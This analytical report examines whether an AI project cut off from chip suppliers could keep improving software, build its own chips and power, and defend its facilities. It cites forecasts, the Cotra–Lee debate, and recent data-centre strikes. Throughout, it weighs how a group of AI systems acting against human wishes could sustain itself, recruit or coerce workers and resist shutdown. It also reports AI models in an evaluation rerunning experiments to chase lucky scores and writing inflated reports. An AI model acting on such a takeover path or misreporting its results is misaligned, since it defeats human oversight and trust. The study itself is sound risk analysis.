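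Some methods also work well only on large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Part of what researchers record as software progress would then depend on having more chips, and a project under an embargo couldn't repeat it. Davidson accepts the point but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He calls on them to publish the data that would test this.

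Experiments also have to share the chips with other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing needed for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. A project under an embargo could move chips among these uses. If it divided its computing as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, moving a third of its training chips to research would double its research computing. It could shift chips this way only a limited number of times, and its next model would have to be smaller or take longer to train.

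Training takes time as well as chips, and the largest runs can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a project could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine-tenths as long, they would fit into 20 months. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, but only if r stayed above 1 after the project had used some of its gains to shorten runs.

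### How far software could improve

Any fixed set of chips has a limit to what it can do, and r must fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs 10^24 operations between birth and about age 30, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. The first AI able to do all AI research will probably need far more operations than that, so they expect that training could become several factors of ten more efficient before it matches human learning. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and human learning may not be the limit on efficiency.

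In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that after AI took over the research, efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching a limit. That is equivalent to about 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. On these estimates, the difficulty of the research would hold back a project under an embargo long before the project ran out of possible improvements.

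### What happened in 2026

AI did a growing share of the work at AI companies in 2026, but none of these companies had a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November, spending on computing was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. These percentages measure how much work AI did, not how much of the resulting progress would have happened without new chips.

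Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new training method with a fixed amount of computing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

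GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but only 15 per cent once Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Its improvement seemed to come from methods it had already learned. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short of the human method.

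The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it let models do research without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, although some were much better than others at choosing and running experiments.

These tests suggest that a group of AI systems without human help would have struggled to keep inventing new methods in mid-2026. They are less informative about a company, which has its own researchers. Owen and Bye also tested only one invention, with very little computing. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied the 3,000 GPU-hours in about six seconds. The stronger models that followed came from companies that had more chips each year.

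Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to organisational investment and more computing power, so its stock of chips was not fixed. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

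OpenAI's figures point to a much sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first and longest stage of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the uncertainty in the model's predictions shrank by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 14 per cent a year after it.

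Such a jump might mean that AI had begun to speed up research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Once the problems were solved, the company could also use computing power that it had accumulated but not yet put into pretraining. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certain.

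OpenAI's computing power was also growing fast throughout this period, so the record can't show that the improvement would have happened on fixed chips. But if gw is right, a company can have large gains in reserve when a cutoff begins, from research it has not yet applied and chips it has not yet used for training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a contrasting reaction from someone at METR, who thinks a large part of AI's effect on research comes from more efficient use of computing rather than the amount.

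Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what software can improve. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss record in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up earlier on three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. Chip supply was also growing then. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020.

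### How long software growth could outlast a cutoff

In a pessimistic case, progress would depend only on experiments, so extra AI researchers would add nothing and research output would stay at its present level. Chan and colleagues' average estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find implies that software would then improve by about the same amount each month, instead of by the same percentage. Starting from their rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, software would be 1.9 times as efficient after six months, compared with 2.5 times at the previous pace. After a year it would be 2.8 times as efficient instead of 6.3 times.

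The gap would appear within months, but progress would continue. After five years, software would be about ten times as efficient as at the start, or about four times if progress started at the slower pace in Patel and Han's small models. Either gain would far outweigh the loss of chips to ordinary failures, as long as technicians kept repairing the servers.

If research work can replace experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, software progress might not slow for years after a cutoff. Once AI could do all the research, progress could accelerate until it approached the limits of the chips. At the lower end of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, progress would slow but still bring several doublings in the first year. The case for acceleration depends on AI that can do research unaided, and in October 2026 the models Epoch AI tested could not.

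A company or state programme doesn't have to wait for such AI, because its human researchers can keep working and can read papers published by outsiders, which a chip embargo doesn't block. A group of AI systems acting against human wishes could read the same papers, but it would have to turn them into working methods itself, which the models in Epoch AI's test did poorly.

The evidence suggests that a chip embargo would slow software growth, perhaps within months, but gives little reason to expect that it would end that growth within five years. An embargo may have a larger effect on a project's position against its rivals. If their computing power tripled each year while the project's stayed the same, they would have nine times as much after two years, and could use it to train larger models and run more experiments. Companies could reduce disagreement by reporting how they divide their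 chips between experiments, training and running models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends this among other measurements.

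## Building more chips, power and machines without outside suppliers

After a cutoff, a project can use better software to get more work out of each chip, but to add chips it has to make them itself, along with the factories, the machines inside those factories and the power plants. No AI company owns such a supply chain, so a company that loses its suppliers stops growing physically once the last deliveries arrive. A large state might be able to keep building with its own industry, while a group of AI systems acting against human wishes might also lack willing workers.

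### When an industry can reproduce itself

A simple model treats all of a project's equipment as one fleet of machines. If the fleet builds m new machines a year for each machine it has, and a share d of the fleet wears out each year, the fleet grows at a rate of m − d. If m equals d, the fleet only replaces what it loses, and if m is below d, it shrinks.

If m = 0.5 and d = 0.15, a fleet of 100 machines makes 50 new ones in a year and loses 15, so it ends the year with 135. At that rate it doubles every 2.3 years.

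A project may also have to spend part of its output on defending itself. If a share s goes to defence, growth falls to (1−s)m − d:

| Share of output spent on defence | Yearly growth | Effect on the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | Doubles in 2.3 years |
| 20% | 25% | Doubles in 3.1 years |
| 40% | 15% | Doubles in 5 years |
| 60% | 5% | Doubles in 14 years |
| 70% | 0% | Stays the same size |
| 80% | −5% | Halves in 13.5 years |

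The fleet stops growing when s reaches 1 − d/m, which is 70 per cent here. If each machine could make only 0.2 new machines a year, the limit would be 25 per cent. Anything the industry makes besides new machines, such as goods for customers, slows growth in the same way.

A real industry has many kinds of equipment, and each kind needs the others. In 1949 the economists David Hawkins and Herbert Simon worked out when such an economy can sustain itself. They showed that making one unit of any good must use up less than one unit of that good, including the amount used to make its other inputs.

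Suppose a project makes only robots and chips. Each robot contains four chips, and making a chip wears out a tenth of a robot. Making a new robot therefore wears out 0.4 of an old one, so the industry can grow. If a less efficient chip factory wears out 0.3 of a robot per chip, each new robot wears out 1.2 old ones, and the industry shrinks even though the project can make every part it needs.

### Parts that a project cannot make

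Suppose every new machine needs one part that only outsiders make, and the project has stockpiled seven of these parts for each machine it starts with. If nothing wears out, the fleet can double three times, reaching eight times its original size. Growth then stops, however good the rest of the industry is.

Wear ends growth sooner, because some of the parts go into replacements. With m = 0.5 and d = 0.15, the fleet peaks at 5.9 times its original size after about six years, then shrinks back to its original size over the next eleven. Doubling the stockpile would extend growth by only about two years. The original stockpile would support survival for much longer, about 47 years, if the project kept its fleet at the original size and used the parts only for replacements.

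Engineers have studied this problem for factories that would copy themselves in space. They use "closure" to mean the share of its own material or parts that such a factory can make. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes a 1980 study of a lunar factory with 80 per cent closure. The first factory would weigh 100 tons, and each copy would need 20 tons of parts from Earth. If every factory copied itself each round, the first doubling would need 20 tons of imports, the second 40 and the third 80, for a total of 140 tons, more than the weight of the original factory.

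*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) explains why designers of these factories often stop short of full closure. Nearly full closure is vastly easier, because making electronics and computer chips takes heavy, advanced equipment that would use up much of the industry's resources. A lunar factory can import its chips, which weigh little. But an AI project mainly wants more chips, so a factory that makes 95 per cent of its own weight but no chips could still leave the project unable to expand.

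High closure can also be mistaken for independence. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) models a settlement whose plant makes 100 tonnes of finished products a year. Once the plant meets all of the settlement's demand, the settlement imports no finished products from Earth, but it still imports 16.1 tonnes a year of materials and support equipment for the plant. Imports have fallen by 84 per cent, but a cutoff could still stop production once the stores ran out.

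A project can raise closure by choosing designs it can build. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that self-replicating machines should use common minerals and simple designs. The *Bootstrapping* paper proposes starting with crude machines that cannot fully reproduce themselves and improving them with each generation. It predicts that the second generation will be worse than the first because local materials are poor.

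An AI project could also begin with older kinds of chip, but it would need more of them to do the same work, and therefore more electricity and equipment. If the increase were large enough, the industry would fail the Hawkins–Simon condition.

In the model behind the bootstrapping proposal, output also depends heavily on how much equipment is landed. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together*, landing 12 tons over a few decades would produce 150 tons of factory hardware, while landing 42 tons could produce up to 100,000 tons, more than 600 times as much. Nobody has built such an industry, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions.

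On Earth, a project would probably struggle to replace the inputs with the fewest suppliers. These include lithography machines, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and several minerals. China processes most of the world's gallium, graphite and rare earths.

Akimitsu finds that this concentration in minerals is mostly due to where countries built refineries. Gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ores, which many countries have, and silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth, so a state could build its own refineries without discovering new deposits. Counting suppliers doesn't show how long that would take, or how much longer it would take to copy a lithography machine.

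A project that generates its own power depends on some of the same minerals. Solar cells require refined silicon, wind turbines use rare-earth magnets and copper, and batteries use graphite and lithium. If the project replaces imported gas with solar panels, it can run for years on the panels it has installed, but it may need imports again to add more.

### An industry without people

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population is the most demanding case of physical growth, because it has no human suppliers or workers. In Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes staying powered from making more copies. To stay powered, the AI systems would need large numbers of robots to repair and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings around them. To multiply, they could at first fit more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient. Later they would have to mine quartz,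 make silicon wafers, print chips and build power plants. To keep growing after that, they would also have to find new materials and technologies as the old ones ran short.

The first of these tasks is harder than passing the survival threshold for a few years. A project can last five years on stored parts, but one that has to last indefinitely must replace everything that wears out, so it needs m to be at least d even if it never grows.

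Cotra's definition also depends on what work people have handed over to machines. An AI might be able to run a power plant with robots, but that ability would not help it if people were still running the plant when they died. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate quickly because it would save them time and money, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. At the start of 2026, she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

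In April she divided the path into stages. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines each one by what would happen to an industry's output if people or machines disappeared from it:

- Adequacy comes when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle.
- Parity comes when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would.
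- Supremacy comes when removing the people would raise output. Chess has reached it, since a human partner only slows a computer down.

She applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, factory equipment and power plants. She thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because AI agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been very surprised to be wrong. She expected adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, or roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031.

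Automated production would come after automated research. Cotra expects that the AIs emerging from that research could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining work would then be deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. She thought such systems might take over the whole process of making more chips and AIs within another year or two.

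Adequacy in production would not by itself make an AI population self-sufficient. It only requires m, the rate at which the machines make new equipment, to be above zero. If m is below d, the rate at which equipment is lost, the fleet shrinks even though the machines keep making more. Cotra writes that by the time production reached supremacy, the machines would be far past self-sufficiency and every country would depend on a fully automated military.

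Cotra has since come to see the research stages as more urgent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), she discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, where she works. The investigation found that the company's AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra thinks this points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Production would also come sooner if robots and factories are limited mainly by the quality of AI, but its timing might hardly change if they are limited by a lack of gears, buildings and practical experience.

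### Cotra and Lee on how long people will be needed

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for Understanding AI, disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra again gives better-than-even odds that it will happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

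Lee's general reason is that machines spread through the physical world more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The robot company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee does not think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits held the robots back.

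Lee and Cotra disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Lee emphasises the difficulty of matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Cotra thinks the larger problem is the AI controlling the robot, so better software could make existing bodies much more useful. But Lee also says that if robots were cheap and reliable, they could do most tasks even with poor hands, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

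His point about repair is harder to answer. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. In the model above, a robot that wears out after a week and cannot be fixed has a d of about 52, so each robot would have to make about 52 replacements a year to keep the fleet the same size. Repairs would lower d, but without people, other robots would have to do them.

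Like Heninger, Lee thinks AI systems would lack tacit knowledge. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault on a particular machine. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, even if they left behind the machines and textbooks.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra adds that AI may become good enough at learning that it can start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error.

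The first answer depends on how much chipmakers gain from automation. Lee suspects that they have already automated most routine tasks and keep the remaining workers for when something breaks. Clara Collier, the discussion's moderator, replied that a shortage of trained people is a recurring obstacle to building chip factories in the United States. Cotra added that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity. Those are good reasons to try further automation, but they don't show that it will succeed. A problem for Cotra's second answer is that experiments in a chip factory are slow, since a batch of advanced wafers takes around three months to process.

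Much of the disagreement is about the last few tasks to be automated. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it when it breaks. These remaining tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1 per cent of its work still needs somebody in Chile. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

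Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She thinks it plausible that thousands of people and millions of robots could be enough in future. Lee thinks thousands of people would be far too few, but is unsure whether the number would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. He accepts that an AI could direct willing people wearing cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them.

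The number of workers needed matters most if the project is a group of AI systems acting against human wishes. The systems might be able to coerce or recruit a few thousand workers, but if they needed tens of millions to keep mines, ports and power grids running across many countries, many of those workers could refuse. Cotra would like someone to work out how many people each part of AI production needs now and to track how that number changes.

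Neither Cotra nor Lee thinks humanoid robots are the only route. Cotra suggests that very advanced AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that something like this may be possible but thinks it could take decades. There is little evidence on how soon it could happen, so Cotra's forecast is hard to test by watching robot factories alone.

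### How fast people could build the robots

Those factories do let us check part of the argument. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They warn against extending that trend far, because it starts from a tiny number and customers buy most humanoids for research or marketing.

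A shortage of one part can limit a whole industry, as with humanoid robots. Their joints need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. A fairly basic humanoid needs six reducers of one type, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four of another, of which it makes about 2 million. Either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought every one. A plentiful supply of other parts, such as the 7 billion cameras made each year, doesn't raise that limit.

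Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers much more easily than the supply of advanced chips. The gears must be precise to micrometres rather than nanometres, and making them doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

They also think that if robots became able to do most manual work and demand took off at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output reached 10 million a year and then doubled every year, the world would have 100 million humanoids by about the end of 2033, ignoring any that wear out.

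Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, so six years would be fast by his standards. Production speed alone does not rule out Cotra's forecast, which depends more on how soon there is a robot capable and durable enough to be worth making in such numbers.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and that suppliers keep delivering. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories, with about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which could speed up production once many capable ones were working. A project cut off from suppliers would also have to make its own reducers, motors and sensors, or use a stockpile.

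Ege Erdil's forecast falls between Cotra's and Lee's. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### Chinese developers under export controls

China offers the best current evidence of how far a state can get without foreign suppliers. The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022, and has worked with allies to restrict its access to chipmaking machines. The cutoff is incomplete, because Chinese developers have bought permitted foreign chips, rented computing power abroad and reportedly used smuggled chips.

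China is well placed to build much of what AI needs besides chips. Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory can take as little as six to nine months there, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Suppliers, assemblers and customers often work in the same industrial areas, which helps them improve parts quickly.

Chinese AI chips are quickly replacing American ones in China. In June 2026, Deng reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate the domestic market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly the whole market.

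Domestic firms could supply 90 per cent of China's chips and still make too few. If a country goes from buying 60 foreign and 40 domestic chips to buying 5 foreign and 45 domestic ones, the domestic share rises from 40 to 90 per cent while the total falls by half. Market share would be better evidence of physical growth if domestic supply were keeping up with demand.

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months, named a chip planned for 2029, and presented a design for linking a million processors. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the company openly admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Linking many processors can make up for weaker chips, but it uses more of them, and they were already in short supply. New designs add no computing power until a factory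 can make them in quantity.

Memory is one constraint on production. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50 per cent in two months, and described the rising cost of memory from global producers as an obstacle to Chinese alternatives. Memory is like the imported part in the model, except that outsiders were still selling it, though at a higher price. Akimitsu's argument that an input's price matters much less than its availability works for gallium, which accounts for a tiny share of a chip's cost, but less well for memory, which accounts for much more.

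Software limits what the domestic chips can run. Developers have written much of the world's AI software for Nvidia's products, and moving a model to another company's chips can take a lot of work. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model. That would make the chips easier for Chinese developers to use, but it would not increase how many factories could produce.

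Comparing how many chips China can make with how many it loses is a better way to judge whether it could grow physically without outside suppliers than measuring the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap might be small because of good software, published research and continued access to foreign chips, even if domestic factories were supplying few.

IFP estimates that a million American chips provide four times the computing power that China can manufacture in a year, so China's yearly output equals roughly 250,000 of those chips. If 3.3 to 9 per cent of chips fail each year, that output could replace the losses in a fleet of between 2.8 million and 7.6 million. A smaller fleet would grow, so a fleet of one million would expand by 16 to 22 per cent in the first year, whereas the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in 2025.

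On these figures, a Chinese state programme could meet a modest version of the physical growth threshold if outsiders stopped selling it finished AI chips but kept selling it everything else. It could keep adding computing power, though probably much more slowly than its American rivals.

It would have more trouble if the cutoff also covered memory and the servicing of chipmaking machines, because China's own lithography machines are still far behind ASML's. Until Chinese companies could supply enough memory and keep their chip factories running without foreign help, growth would last only as long as the stored memory, spare parts and imported machines.

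## Protecting facilities from forcible shutdown

A state programme that made all its own chips would still have to stop others from destroying them. Whether it could, and so pass the defence threshold, depends on who the attackers are.

### Police, armies, foreign states and coalitions

Police with a court order can usually shut down a facility without breaking anything. They can order the company to switch off its machines or tell the power company to disconnect the site, and employees who refuse risk arrest. An appeal may delay the shutdown by some months, but the company's guards can't lawfully keep the police out. A private company therefore fails the defence threshold against its own country's police, unless the courts or the government take its side.

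If someone at the site resists the police, the host country's government may send the army. Soldiers can storm the site, or they can close the roads and wait for the generators to run out of fuel. A company can't stop either by force. Its best protection is the government's reluctance to give the order, perhaps because banks and hospitals depend on the site.

A foreign state has to sabotage the site, attack it from a distance or persuade the host government to act, and the host may strike back against sabotage or an attack. A coalition of states can share the burden of an attack and also refuse to sell the parts for repairs. But its members have to agree first, and the project may be able to win one of them over.

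The police and the army defend a state programme, so the attackers that matter are foreign. A company also has to consider its own government. A group of AI systems acting against human wishes could face every kind of attacker at once, along with technicians who might cut the power.

### Five sources of protection

A project can withstand an attacker in five ways, and a private firm can manage only some of them by itself:

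| Source | How it protects a project | What a private firm can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Makes the attack fail | Hire guards and strengthen buildings, but not run air defences |
| Rapid repair | Shortens the time that damage keeps a site closed | Store parts and train staff, if suppliers will sell to it |
| Dispersal or concealment | Leaves other sites working, or keeps the attacker from finding them | Spread work over its own sites, though large ones are hard to hide |
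| Deterrence | Makes the attacker expect that attacking will cost too much | Very little, since it has no lawful way to hit back |
| Protection by a state | Adds a government's forces, laws and alliances | Ask for it |

Denial has to work almost every time. If air defences have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, the chance that they stop all of 20 drones is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If they have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, this rises to about 82 per cent. The defences also use up output that the project could have used for growth.

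Customers' dependence on a firm can indirectly deter its own government from shutting it down. If closing a data centre would stop payments and taxis across the country, the government that closes it will face a political backlash. But a foreign enemy may want exactly that disruption, so the same dependence can make the firm a more attractive target in a war.

Governments that protect firms can also make demands of them. A decree that President Vladimir Putin issued in August 2026 allows the Russian state to take over the administration of poorly protected facilities, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL. A firm subject to such a takeover might gain better defences but lose control of its data centre.

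### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, early in its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Iranian drones struck two in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in April, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

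By 10 May, the UAE's air defences had destroyed 2,265 drones and 580 missiles from Iran. No private firm could have matched that, yet these defences still did not keep every drone away from Amazon's buildings.

The strikes also defeated Amazon's main safeguard against outages. The company divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep copies of their work in several zones. This works well if the zones fail independently. If each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of a long outage in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year would then be one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply in a war, because one enemy can strike several zones within days. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain spanned several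 zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand.

On 15 September, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline. Dispersal did not protect the buildings, but most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

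Amazon has promised to replace the damaged equipment, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that it gave no timeline for recovery. The company wasn't short of money, since Haranas puts its planned 2026 infrastructure spending at $220 billion, and nobody had cut it off from suppliers. It may have seen little point in hurrying to rebuild where Iran could strike again. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The six months are therefore weak evidence of how fast Amazon could have repaired the sites if it had been desperate to reopen them.

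The attacks have also affected plans for AI data centres in the region. The UAE is reportedly reviewing Stargate UAE, a campus that its developers first planned to cover ten square miles and that Iran has explicitly threatened. According to Tom's Hardware, the country is considering underground data centres. Building underground is a form of denial, but a campus of that size would probably take longer and cost more to build that way.

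### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia repeatedly struck data centres in Kyiv in late September. Attacks overnight into 24 September damaged equipment at several internet and hosting companies, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). The strikes disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, and the attack of 25 September killed at least three people (TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026)).

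The attack on 25 September damaged a data centre in an office building belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, but the company said all its services continued from backup sites. The next day, Russia hit another office building, where Cosmonova ran a data centre. Cosmonova had to shut the data centre down, which interrupted broadcasts by several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

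Some of the damage was permanent. On 1 October, the owner of another Kyiv data centre, dline.ua, confirmed that Russian forces had destroyed it. On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a Datagroup data centre, and the company said it could not restore the site (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)). Backup sites can keep a service running after such a loss, but each site the company loses leaves it with fewer backups.

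Russia's Defence Ministry said it was striking the data centres because they handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine struck Russian data centres in October and called this a response. Russia then carried out the strike of 19 October, so neither side's ability to retaliate had deterred the other. These strikes are a poor test of deterrence in peacetime, because the two countries were already bombing each other's refineries, power stations and ports. The threat of losing some data centres added little to the damage each already expected.

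### Yandex and Sberbank

Yandex is Russia's leading internet company. It runs search, email, maps, taxis and deliveries, and it trains AI models on three supercomputers built from Nvidia A100 chips. Western sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made such chips hard to replace. The Russian technology expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that the equipment still reached Russia, but at high prices and by indirect routes, because buyers had to find a seller who wasn't afraid of sanctions.

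Yandex nevertheless kept the machines running for more than four years. The most powerful, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in 2021 and 101st in October 2026. Other countries had been building larger machines, so its fall in the rankings does not mean it had got worse. Yandex had passed the survival threshold against an incomplete cutoff of chips, but it was falling behind in physical growth.

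Yandex could not protect its data centres from Ukrainian drones, which struck three of the six within four days. A few days later, drones struck a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the other leading Russian developer of AI. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) gives the dates and locations of the Yandex strikes, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives the size of the Kaluga site.

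| Date in October 2026 | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 | Yandex, Sasovo, with two supercomputers | Fire; the whole site stopped |
| Night of 8–9 | Yandex, Kaluga, 63 megawatts and 1.4 million square feet | Several sections completely disabled |
| Night of 10–11 | Yandex, Vladimir, with the third supercomputer | Supercomputer out of service |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | No disruption to services, according to Sberbank |

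The drone strikes on Yandex disrupted taxis, car-sharing, food delivery, maps, email, banking and streaming, as well as government agencies that used the company's infrastructure. A month later Yandex had restored what it called "key features", but its engineers were still trying to restore the rest (The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026)). At the end of October the company withdrew its financial forecast for the year.

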